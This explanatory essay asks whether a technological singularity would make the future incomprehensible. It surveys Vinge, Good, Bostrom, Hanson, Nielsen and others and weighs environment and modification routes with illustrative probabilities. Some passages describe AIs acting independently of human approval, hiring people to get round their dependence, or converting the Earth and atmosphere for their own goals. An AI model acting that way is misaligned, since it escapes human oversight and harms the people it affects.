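# Would a technological singularity make the future incomprehensible?

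## What the singularity is and what "incomprehensible" could mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence appears and technology changes extremely fast. Most accounts of how it would begin rely on an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The process ends in superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. Many writers also claim that people cannot understand the future after such a period. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, did the most to associate the word "singularity" with this claim. Some later writers have treated the claim as a prediction, while others have made it part of the definition of a singularity.

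The worry predates the term "technological singularity". In 1847 R. Thornton, who edited a periodical called the *Primitive Expounder*, complained that schoolchildren would no longer do their sums because a new mechanical calculator could perform the four operations of arithmetic. He wondered whether such machines might one day find a way to fix their own defects and then "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind". *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists this remark first. It contains both parts of the later idea, self-improvement and incomprehensibility.

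### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term dates from 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster pace of technology and of changes in how people live. He wrote that this pace gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has one at x = 0, and its value grows without limit as x approaches that point. Ulam's sentence is about pace and doesn't mention superhuman machines, and Ulam did not call the future incomprehensible. Danaylov also records an "alleged" definition by von Neumann, a moment after which progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated",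 but those words don't appear in the sentence by Ulam that Sandberg (2009) quotes in *An overview of models of technological singularity*.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design machines better than people can. The machines it designed would do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He was therefore assuming that a mind far beyond ours could explain at least one important thing to us.

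Vinge joined the two ideas and drew a darker conclusion about human understanding. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as a "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In that piece, which Danaylov excerpts, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that science-fiction writers already faced this problem, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for its world to stay intelligible.

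Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium. He named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhuman entity. The link between person and computer might become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. The differences among these matter when asking who would fail to understand the future, because close interfaces and improved biology change people, while an awakened computer is separate from them and a network that includes its users is a mixture.

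In all four cases, Vinge expected superhuman minds to drive progress, including the creation of still more capable minds, on shorter and shorter time scales. Animals, he argued, often adapt no faster than natural selection, which works by trial in the actual world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would begin a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. At that point, Vinge wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

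The essay's best-known phrase describes how this looked to novelists. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in specific stories what technology may do, and more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future. This is thin evidence, since writers may fail to find a plot because of the limits of their craft as much as the limits of their foresight. But it does show that Vinge meant a failure of extrapolation by people living before the event.

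Although later writers often credit the 1993 essay with the black-hole comparison, it mentions an avalanche and a shock wave in a fluid, but no black hole or event horizon (the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing, not even light, can escape). The phrase "event horizon" came from the guest editor of the *Whole Earth Review* issue that printed a slightly changed version of the essay as Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993). The editor's introduction described a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable.

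The two images imply different limits on understanding. The equations of general relativity break down at the center of a black hole, so a future that resembled the center would be incomprehensible to everyone. A horizon hides the inside only from those who stay outside. A traveler can fall through it, and physicists can calculate what the crossing will be like. People on this side of such a horizon could not understand the future beyond it, but anyone who crossed could.

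Vinge later explained the term more soberly, in a reply to comments on the concept that the economist Robin Hanson had invited in 1998. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records the exchange. Vinge wrote that the term was a metaphor from general relativity for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description; nothing had to become infinite. Slides for Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* similarly describe what lies beyond as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

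In the 1998 reply, Vinge also reduced the claim to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for a few more years, and its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The comparison is fairly modest, since a phone is already less understandable to its owner than a plow was. Hanson had objected to the word "unknowable" but had few objections to the new wording; Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. But Vinge had not entirely given up the idea. He separated a mild form of the claim, which he thought still very credible, from the strong form that later caught on, for which he admitted having an intuition but no killer argument.

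### Three claims under one name

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the thirteen commentators, distinguished three claims that people were calling the singularity. The first, verticality, is that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. The second, superintelligence, is that minds far beyond human ones will exist. The third, unpredictability, is that people cannot foresee what comes after. Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe all three but had not made clear whether all three were part of the definition. If progress became extremely fast and superintelligence arrived, but people had predicted a fair amount of what followed, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about it.

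Bostrom called that a purely verbal question, but he regretted that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, because it stopped them from thinking further. The claim that a singularity is unpredictable is also very strong, because it means that we cannot know what the world would be like afterwards, not just that we don't know now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well, because they couldn't tell what their actions would lead to.

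Sandberg surveyed the literature eleven years later and counted nine meanings of the term, some of them far from Vinge's. One is the inflection point at which growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. Another is infinite progress in a finite time, which few if any people think plausible. Sandberg sorted the main uses into three groups and credited Bostrom with noticing them: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and a prediction horizon. According to Sandberg, some critics wrongly took the word to imply a literal mathematical infinity and dismissed the subject as unphysical.

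The three claims are separate in the sense that any of them could hold without the others, and two of the models in Sandberg's survey make this concrete. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, all the thinking is done by ordinary human beings. More people have more ideas, and new technology builds on old, so the level of technology A grows in proportion both to itself and to the population L:

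A′ = B·L·A, where B is a constant.

Better technology supports more people, while output per head stays at subsistence. Combining the two relations gives

L′ = k·L², where k is another constant.

A population twice as large therefore adds people four times as fast, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In the real world, something outside the model would intervene before then, but the equations produce runaway acceleration without any superhuman mind.

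Superintelligence can also arrive without acceleration. Sandberg formalizes a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays fixed and machine intelligence rises linearly, Y = a + bt. Machine intelligence eventually passes the human level and keeps rising at the same rate. Observers might well perceive a sudden leap where there was none, because people are bad at telling apart levels of ability far below their own.

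Neither model settles what people could foresee. Prediction can fail without acceleration or a superior mind, as it does for next year's share prices. Bostrom doubted that the future would be unpredictable even if verticality and superintelligence both came true. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and called extreme speed a plausible side effect. Without superhuman intelligence, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. Evidence for fast growth, or even for superintelligence, is therefore evidence for an incomprehensible future only if a further argument connects the two.

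Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superintelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality running very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is different in kind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever reach a human insight. An upload is a working copy of a particular human mind that runs on a computer. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) conceded that the most conservative form of upload would be superhuman only in the weak sense. A world full of fast uploads might be exhausting to follow, but its inhabitants would think as people do. The case for incomprehensibility is much stronger if the new minds are of the strong kind.

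### Four senses of "incomprehensible"

"Incomprehensible" also needs defining. It can mean at least four things, and the 1993 essay uses all four without distinguishing them.

"Incomprehensible" can mean that people cannot predict the future. In a lottery draw, for example, everyone can see how the drum works, but nobody knows which balls will fall out. The opaque wall is a claim about prediction. Prediction comes in degrees, so the claim does too. A person may have no idea of the winning numbers and still be sure that most ticket holders will lose.

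The future could also be incomprehensible in the sense that nobody could explain it to us. If a family has to move because mortgage rates changed, the parents cannot give a three-year-old the real reason in terms the child can follow. Vinge imagined that even a world run by kindly machines would be "a new universe we never really understood", and elsewhere compared people's position to that of goldfish. This sense concerns the learner's capacity, so it excludes subjects that are merely very long or tedious. It applies only if there are truths that people could not understand with any amount of time, simplification or note-taking.

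The future could also be incomprehensible in the sense that we can't imagine what its inhabitants' lives feel like from the inside. Someone deaf from birth can master acoustics and read a score without knowing what an orchestra sounds like. Vinge asked what happens when pieces of a self can be copied and merged, or when self-awareness can grow and shrink to suit the problem at hand. We can describe such a creature without knowing what it would be like to be one.

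In the last sense of "incomprehensible", people might be unable to judge whether the future is good or bad. Suppose a childhood friend enters a silent monastery. The friend's letters explain the reasons clearly and seem content, but one may still have no idea whether the life has gone well, because the friend has given up the standards one would use to judge it. Vinge thought the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. If a person makes a promise and then becomes two people, for example, ordinary morality has no settled answer about which of them must keep it. But Vinge also believed that some notions of ethics would apply in such an era.

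None of the four guarantees another. The lottery is unpredictable but easy to explain. The deaf student of acoustics can predict and explain sound, and lacks only the experience of hearing it. Hal Finney (1998), writing on the mailing list where that year's discussion continued, suggested that people might be to superintelligent minds as ants are to us and still predict some of their behavior, as ants do with ours. People might also be able to predict, explain and picture a future in detail, yet be unsure whether to welcome it. So showing that superhuman minds would have experiences we cannot have does not show whether we could forecast what they would build.

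Whether the future would be incomprehensible also depends on who is trying to understand it. People alive today have the hardest task, because they must guess at inventions that nobody has made. Unmodified people who live through a singularity could observe the new world, ask questions about it and have things explained to them. Nobody in 1900 foresaw the web browser, yet many people now in their eighties use one. They are only a few generations removed from the people of 1900 and have the same kind of brain, but they could have the browser explained to them.

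A third audience is people who have changed themselves. Vinge hoped that humans might become their own successors, and the 2005 slides raise the possibility that amplified intelligence would let researchers keep up with accelerating events. Such people might find the new world no more baffling than we find the present one. The gap in understanding could then lie between them and their former selves. Vinge asked what fellow-feeling a mind that kept growing could have, looking back, with the soul it was originally. If the change went far enough, these people would be posthuman, descendants of humans so altered that they no longer count as human. Whether "we" would understand the future therefore depends partly on whether "we" includes them.

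The claim that the future after a singularity would be incomprehensible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who would be trying to understand that future, and when. The opaque wall that novelists faced in 1993 was a failure of prediction by people living before a singularity. It is at most weak evidence about what an unmodified person could learn in a world that already contained superintelligence.

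### If a singularity came

The question is whether the future would be incomprehensible if a singularity came, and if so, in which of the four senses and to whom. A reader who thinks a singularity is far-fetched can still ask this, just as one can ask how a war would affect grain prices without expecting a war.

Whether a singularity will happen is a separate question and is still disputed. Vinge was never certain that it would. In 1998 he gave half-joking odds that ranked a very sudden singularity first and no singularity second. He thought there might be no singularity because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis are too ambitious, and that well-known philosophical arguments for it, by David Chalmers and by Bostrom, give it too little support.

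AI researchers have also been split. In a 2017 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 29 percent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent put the chance at about even, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. By 2026, some leaders of companies that build AI were describing the singularity as already under way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that it had arrived, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year.

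## The argument that a singularity alone is not enough

Suppose that a singularity does come. Machines surpass the best human minds, and inventions arrive faster than anyone can catalog them. It may seem obvious that people would then lose track of what was going on. One argument against that inference runs as follows:

1. A singularity adds intelligence and technical knowledge to the world. By itself it changes neither people's surroundings nor people.
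2. The future becomes incomprehensible only if independent AIs radically alter the physical environment, or if people modify their own mental or bodily capacities. (An independent AI is one that acts on a large scale without needing human direction or approval.)
3. A singularity guarantees neither of those developments.
4. A singularity therefore does not guarantee an incomprehensible future.

The two developments can be called the environment route, in which the world changes, and the modification route, in which minds change. Both rest on the idea that understanding is a relation between a mind and a world. Most people understand the present world tolerably well. They know what a hospital is for and roughly what their neighbors want. If the hospital, the neighbors and the person trying to understand them all stayed the same, it is hard to see how a brilliant machine somewhere else could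 make the hospital or the neighbors baffling.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this two-route form, but its parts have been published, most of them in the 1998 exchange on Vinge's concept, to which Hanson invited 34 people. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, doubted that superior machines would take over human affairs. Max More, a philosopher, and Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, doubted that superior thinking would quickly lead to physical change. Vinge's own list of ways to reach superhuman intelligence already included both separate machines and altered people. Sandberg complained that writers on the singularity often conflate elements that probably, but not necessarily, occur in parallel.

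The first step can hold even though a singularity includes extremely fast technical change, because such change need not alter people's surroundings. If a patent office received a million brilliant designs tonight, the street outside would look the same in the morning. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the exchange on a mailing list, Finney expected new ideas to leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that growth had long worked this way, since people have always had more ideas than they could carry out. In the same discussion, More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because he thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and firms, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity rose much.

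But More made an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) when the superintelligence arrived. This is a large exception, because a superintelligence with automated factories would not have to wait for people to approve its plans. Knowing how to do something is different from having done it, but nobody can count on a long delay between the two.

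The argument also has a logical gap. Each route could be uncertain even if one of them was bound to happen, just as a coin toss is bound to give heads or tails but neither result is certain. The third step therefore needs a stronger claim, that both routes can fail in the same future. That seems right. A future in which governments tightly control AIs and most people decline to have their brains altered contains no contradiction, and it isn't very strange.

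The argument also depends on what "incomprehensible" means. If it means only "unpredictable", the second step is false, because nobody can predict who will win an election in 2060 even if no machine rearranges the planet. The argument works best if "incomprehensible" means that people who lived through a singularity could not have the resulting world explained to them.

### Conditions on the environment route

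For AIs to make the world incomprehensible by themselves, they must act independently, have the physical means to remake it, have some reason to do so, and produce something people cannot understand.

Vinge thought a machine more intelligent than people would almost automatically be independent of them. He wrote in the 1993 essay that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The comparison overlooks the control people could have over a machine. Rabbits did not design people, choose what people would care about, or have a way to switch them off. Independence also comes in degrees. A machine might be free to run a warehouse but need human approval to buy another one.

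Benford predicted that any group which advanced beyond the rest of humanity would still need ordinary necessities, and would have to protect them against people who resented its success. Its physical power would therefore still depend on dealing with everyone else. Vinge disagreed on this point alone, replying that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) gives some reason to side with Benford, at least early on. He compares people's place in cities, financial markets and naval carrier groups to that of vital organs in an animal, because these systems depend on people to operate and maintain them. But this dependence is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an AI with money could hire people, and people do a great deal of work for employers whose plans they have never seen.

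Bostrom argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that no law of nature makes a sufficiently intelligent being revolt in favor of a worthier goal. He could imagine one whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and the only puzzle was why anyone would build it. The example suggests that a superintelligence's reason to transform the world depends on whether its goal has a stopping point. A machine built to produce as much as possible of something, whether benches or happiness, has a reason to keep converting the world, while one built to make the trains in one city run on time has much less, although a spare power station might still be useful to it.

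Other writers thought that nearly any superintelligence would want the raw material. Eliezer Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 exchange described ordinary physics as hideously wasteful, because a basketball in flight uses an astronomical number of particles to work out one simple curve, when the same matter could be a computer that simulated the basketball with almost all its power to spare. He wrote of a last sunrise before machines turn the Earth and Sun into computing elements. A piece in Discover magazine makes the related point that artificial general intelligences could do enormous harm without hostility, just by ignoring our preferences. They might remove or alter the atmosphere for their own purposes, and a change of a few dozen degrees would wipe us out.

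These examples support the claim that machines might radically alter the environment, but they give much weaker support to the claim that the result would be incomprehensible. A planet without air would be lethal, but a child could understand why. A universe of park benches would be very easy to describe. The last condition, incomprehensibility, is therefore separate, and people who argue that superintelligence is dangerous don't need to establish it. Whether humans could be unable to explain such a future depends largely on universality, the claim that any mind capable of abstract reasoning can understand whatever any other mind can, given time and external memory.

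### Conditions on the modification route

People could instead change themselves. This would make the future incomprehensible only if deep changes were possible, people wanted them, and governments and neighbors permitted them. The changes would also have to spread beyond a few enthusiasts and alter how people think and what motivates them.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter judged that physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity based on drugs or genetic engineering. His judgment concerns how a singularity could start. Once machines had started one, they could do the medical research, and changes that human biologists could never have managed might become routine.

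People could come to want a deep change because they want to keep living, even if few would want it for its own sake. Vinge could imagine living a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but wrote that to live a million or a billion he would have to become "something much, much greater". On this view, anyone who keeps preferring not to die would eventually have to change that much too. This is a good argument about very long lives, but it mostly matters tens of thousands of years from now.

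The 1998 commentators disagreed about permission and spread, which are social matters. Benford thought that most of humanity would not take part in a singularity, because nothing works perfectly, and glitches and failures of support would interrupt any group that tried to pull away. Finney foresaw a "social shear", with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could, others hanging back, and still others trying to hold society together. Sandberg compared how fast new technologies appear with how fast they reach everybody. Swedes had nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost all its owners were rich, but by 1998 a sizable share of the population had one and it no longer conferred status. If modification spread like the phone, a gap between altered and unaltered people might open and close within a generation.

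Self-modification would most bewilder people living at the time if it were common enough to reshape society but a large minority still refused it. If only a few people modified themselves, the rest would find those few very puzzling, but ordinary life would go on. If everyone did, the future might be incomprehensible only to people today, who would not be living in it.

Depth may be the hardest condition to meet. We could still follow the reasons of a person with perfect recall and a replaceable heart. Even uploading may not change people enough. In the discussion among Finney and colleagues, Vinge wrote that if uploads merely ran faster, even immortality would have consequences only within "the compass of the original blueprint". Changes to motive would matter more. If people could delete jealousy or the wish for company, much of what we know about families, courts and novels would stop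 applying to them.

### Nielsen's three hypotheses

The nearest thing to a forerunner of the whole argument is Nielsen's comment of 1998. Nielsen thought that Vinge's conception of the singularity required three separate hypotheses to be true:

- **The Dominant AI Hypothesis.** Within a few decades, AIs will emerge that dominate every area of life on Earth in which human superiority used to be important.
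- **The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis.** If dominant AI arises, people will not be able to make predictions beyond that point.
- **The Defeatist Hypothesis.** New technologies will enable anything that the laws of physics allow, so it is pointless to try to make predictions.

He regarded the coming of dominant AI as highly questionable, and the two claims about prediction as far too pessimistic.

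Nielsen's Incomprehensibility Hypothesis is narrower than its name suggests, because he took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". By prediction he meant only judging some futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. In a passage that *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes, Nielsen wrote that by this standard it was "ridiculous" to claim that we can't make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI.

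Nielsen is surely right, but his point shows little because the bar is so low. Someone who could only rule out a handful of impossible machines would have made useful predictions but would still not understand the future. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are most of what people would want to know about.

He had a better reply to defeatism. Even if machines could one day do everything physics allows, nobody yet knows what that is. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. They needed only elementary facts that had been available since the 1920s. So people can discover limits on technologies that they cannot build or even describe.

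Nielsen's case against dominance is the part of his comment most relevant to the environment route. He disputed the common assumption that superintelligent machines would come to dominate. Very intelligent entities may have neither the inclination nor the capacity to run other people's lives. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. Nielsen's more extreme example was bacteria, which, like people, have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what one means by dominant. If superintelligent machines took up a niche that people do not seriously occupy, they would have little incentive to push people out of theirs. In this "Limited AI" scenario, as Nielsen called it, human beings would remain number one in many areas, as predictable or unpredictable as before, and might use the machines much as they have used the *Penicillium* fungus.

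Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible. He also mentioned a scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth while ruthless competition prevails everywhere else. But he added that second-rate and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck in our territory. The departure of the best minds would be little comfort if those that stayed were still far beyond us.

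Separate niches also offer limited protection. People are not hostile to freshwater mussels and don't compete with them for food, but they harm them by damming rivers. Bacteria have survived alongside people because they are numerous and evolve quickly, whereas humans are few and evolve slowly compared with software. Bacteria have also survived without understanding people. If humans lived comfortably alongside superintelligent machines, that would show that they didn't need to understand the machines, but they might still be unable to.

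Limited AI addresses only the environment route, because a community that the machines left entirely alone might still buy the machines' medicines and use them to rewire its members.

### Possible third routes

The second step of the argument allows only two ways for the future to become incomprehensible, but at least three cases seem to fit neither.

The future could become incomprehensible even if AIs remade the world on human orders. If a government told its machines to redesign farming, there might be no agronomist within ten years who could say why the new fields worked. This could happen without independent AIs and without anyone being modified. The people who gave the orders might not understand the outcome because they chose only the goal and left the means to the machines. Bostrom made the same point about much larger projects, arguing that even if we knew the future would contain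 as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to work out what the universe would have to look like.

Human control offers a protection that is lost when the machine is independent, because someone who has to approve a plan can refuse until the machine explains it. How much this helps depends on whether an explanation is possible and on what the person would lose by refusing. A farm minister whose rivals approve everything unread may not keep refusing for long. It seems best to drop "independent" from the second step and to treat human oversight as making incomprehensible results less likely.

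In a second case, a machine society becomes opaque while our surroundings stay the same. One would expect this from inward growth, Hutter's term for computing that gets denser in a fixed amount of matter. *Can Intelligence Explode?* raises the possibility that a very advanced virtual world would look like random noise to people watching from outside. Vinge similarly suggested that people might mistake a superintelligence for another force of nature.

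A future can contain something incomprehensible without being incomprehensible overall, just as a town can contain a building that nobody has ever been inside. Benford thought that if part of humanity went "beyond view", the rest would barely be aware of it. That is plausible as long as the sealed society takes nothing in and sends nothing out. If it needs ever more electricity, or if the rest of humanity starts to act on its advice, what happens inside it matters to everyone else. This case is therefore a real exception to the second step, but a mild one if the society is completely sealed off.

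In the third and most serious case, institutions could run too fast for people to follow. Roden's example is Economics 2.0, a system in Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* that displaces human social arrangements. It allocates resources by computing supply and demand too fast for anyone burdened with the "narrative chain" of personal consciousness. Autonomous software agents trade with one another, and a log of their bids and requests replaces a point of view. Neither unmodified people nor their moderately enhanced descendants can keep up.

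Economics 2.0 relies on speed more than on depth. Chalmers (2010) pointed out that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent. An economy could therefore move too fast for people to keep up even if none of its traders were especially clever. People would lose the ability to predict events or respond in time, but they might still be able to explain them afterwards. Given the trading log and a few years, someone could perhaps work out why the price of copper doubled on a particular day.

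In the discussion among Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments go. He said markets and companies had produced things too large for any one mind, and he had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. In his view, a chief executive may be an ordinary human being but makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of earlier processing.

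If he is right, opaque institutions are no cause for alarm, because people have lived with them for generations. But the comparison fails because the knowledge of how an airplane works, though spread across many people, is still held by people. Somebody at Boeing understands each part and can explain it. In Economics 2.0, no human would understand the parts well enough to explain them.

In Stross's story, the system also pulverizes inhabited planets and converts them to more "productive" uses. At that stage it is an example of the environment route. A tamer version makes a better counterexample. If automated markets set only wages, rents and credit, and left every building standing, people could still lose their homes for reasons that nobody they knew could explain.

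The obvious fix is to let "surroundings" include institutions as well as physical things. With that change, and without the word "independent", the second step is hard to deny, since it amounts to little more than the claim that either the world or the people must change. But counting institutions makes it easier for a singularity to make the future incomprehensible, which weakens the assurance that it might not. Remaking the physical world takes mines, factories and time, whereas remaking a payment system may take some software and the agreement of a few banks.

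### How likely "not guaranteed" could be

Careful writers who expect an incomprehensible future rarely say that it is certain. Hutter, for example, wrote that society would "quite plausibly" become incomprehensible to present-day humans near a singularity. An argument that such a future is not certain may therefore not change these writers' minds. A calculation with invented numbers shows how little that conclusion rules out.

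We assume that a singularity has happened and group the conditions so that each route has three. Each number below is the chance that a condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Route | Conditions | Invented chances | Chance of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | AIs act independently; they have the means and a reason to remake the world; people cannot understand the result | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15 |
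| Modification | Deep changes are possible; people want them, governments permit them and they spread; they alter thought and motive | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.14 |

If the routes are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.85 × 0.86, or about 0.73, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27 percent. If all six numbers are instead 0.8, each route has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 chance of succeeding, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.488², or about 76 percent. Incomprehensibility is "not guaranteed" in either case, but in the second it is more likely than not.

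Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, warned that a story with many steps can be improbable even if each step is probable. This is why three conditions at 0.8 each give little better than an even chance. But anyone can make a story seem less probable by dividing it into more steps. If we split each route into five conditions and still gave each one 0.8, the chance of at least one route would fall from 76 percent to 55 percent, although nothing about the world had changed. The more conditions a route is divided into, the more probable each one should be once the earlier ones hold. For example, an AI that already acts independently and owns factories has probably found some reason to use them.

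The objections about third routes raise the overall chance. If AIs can make the world incomprehensible while following human orders, the environment route no longer requires them to act independently of humans. With the other cautious figures unchanged, the chance of that route rises from 0.15 to 0.25, and the overall chance rises from 27 percent to about 36 percent. If we instead keep the original figures for both routes and add opaque institutions as a third, with a statistically independent chance of 0.2, the total is about 42 percent.

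All of this assumes that the routes are independent, which is unlikely. A more natural assumption is that they reinforce each other, with people upgrading themselves to cope with a world that AIs have remade. This need not affect the chance that at least one route happens. If the environment route has a chance of 0.15, and the modification route has a chance of 0.14 whenever the environment route fails, the total is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.14, which is again 27 percent. Upgrades that people adopt in response to a remade world don't add to this total, because the environment route has already happened. They do make it more likely that both routes happen, and a person facing both would be worse off than a person facing one.

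The routes may also share causes. Molecular manufacturing could let AIs rebuild the landscape and doctors rebuild brains, while a strict government might forbid both. The routes would then tend to succeed or fail together. If each route's own chance stays the same, this lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, because more of the successes occur in the same futures. In the cautious case, that chance could fall as low as 15 percent.

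The routes might also be substitutes, so that the failure of one would make the other more likely. For example, a society that kept its AIs firmly under control could decide to improve its people instead, so as not to waste the opportunity. In the cautious case, this could raise the total to 29 percent at most. But if each route has a chance of 0.512, the two chances add up to more than 1. If the routes were then perfect substitutes, at least one would always happen, and a singularity would guarantee an incomprehensible future.

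## Whether human minds could understand much greater ones

Both routes lead to an incomprehensible future only if greater minds would know or build things that people could never understand. Vinge supported this idea mainly by comparing the gap between superhuman minds and people to the gap between people and goldfish. In a 2008 interview included in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. In another interview, Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, he said that a flatworm could not imagine opera. In a 1998 message, he wrote that the change would be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and added the goldfish in parentheses with a smiley.

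If superhuman minds were to people as people are to animals, how much people could understand would depend on the animal. Chimpanzees form alliances, hold grudges and can learn what a key is for, so people in their position would grasp a fair amount of what superhuman minds wanted, though few of their reasons. If the gap were as wide as the one between flatworms and humans, people wouldn't know that there was anything to understand.

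### Hanson's reply

Hanson objected in 1998 that the comparison assumes a single scale of intelligence, on which no creature can understand those well above it. He thought that understanding another mind depends mainly on whether a creature can think abstractly at all, and then on how much it knows about minds in general. Goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly, not because people are too clever for them. They have no theories about anything, including other goldfish. The general language that humans acquired as they evolved lets them state and examine claims about almost any subject, including minds unlike their own.

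He added that very stupid computer programs can take in nearly anything that people explain to them in enough detail. If so, a wide gap in intelligence between teacher and pupil does not by itself prevent an explanation. But such a program may not understand what it stores.

Hanson also pointed to the sciences of mind. Researchers learned a great deal about quantum computers in a few years of serious work, long before anyone could build a useful one. Vinge's own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* features the Tines, aliens who are each a small pack of doglike animals sharing one mind, and readers follow them without much trouble. These successes are encouraging, but they are a biased sample, because anything people have understood so far must be something people can understand.

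In his response, Vinge kept his intuition but described a tamer kind of superhuman that he had come to find plausible. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the part that is aware of itself is probably small. A superhuman mind might have a self-aware part no deeper than a person's, sitting on top of a vastly larger unconscious organization. It would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People could talk to such a creature, but it might explain its best ideas about as well as they can explain how they recognize a face. (A mind that did not think in anything like sentences would be harder to question.)

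The comparison with animals also treats both minds as fixed. When Vinge described the singularity at a 1982 conference, Moravec answered that it would look smooth and quite clear to anyone who took part. For people who stayed as they were, Hanson's reply weakens the goldfish comparison as a claim about explanation, but the comparison holds up better as a claim about imagination. Bostrom accepted that people might be like goldfish in having no idea how the intense bliss of some posthumans would feel, but he thought people could still predict much of what posthumans would do.

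### The argument for universality

The science fiction writer Greg Egan went further than Hanson. He told the philosopher Russell Blackford in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) that he believed humans had already crossed a threshold that put them on an equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. As an analogy, he said his 1988 Amiga could do any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Aliens with a billion-year head start would know a lot that people do not, he said, but people could come to understand it with enough patience "and a very large notebook".

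This is universality, and the argument underneath it comes from the theory of computation:

1. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited paper tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. His model was a human clerk calculating with pencil and paper.
2. Turing proved that one such machine can imitate all the others. If someone writes another machine's rules on its tape, this universal machine does whatever the other machine would have done.
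3. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Every realistic general scheme for calculation that mathematicians have proposed since has turned out to have the same power or less.
4. A superintelligence would be a physical object. If computers can simulate any physical process, a universal machine could reproduce its thinking.
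5. A person with enough time and paper can follow a table of rules, and can therefore act as a universal machine.
6. So people could understand anything that a superintelligence could.

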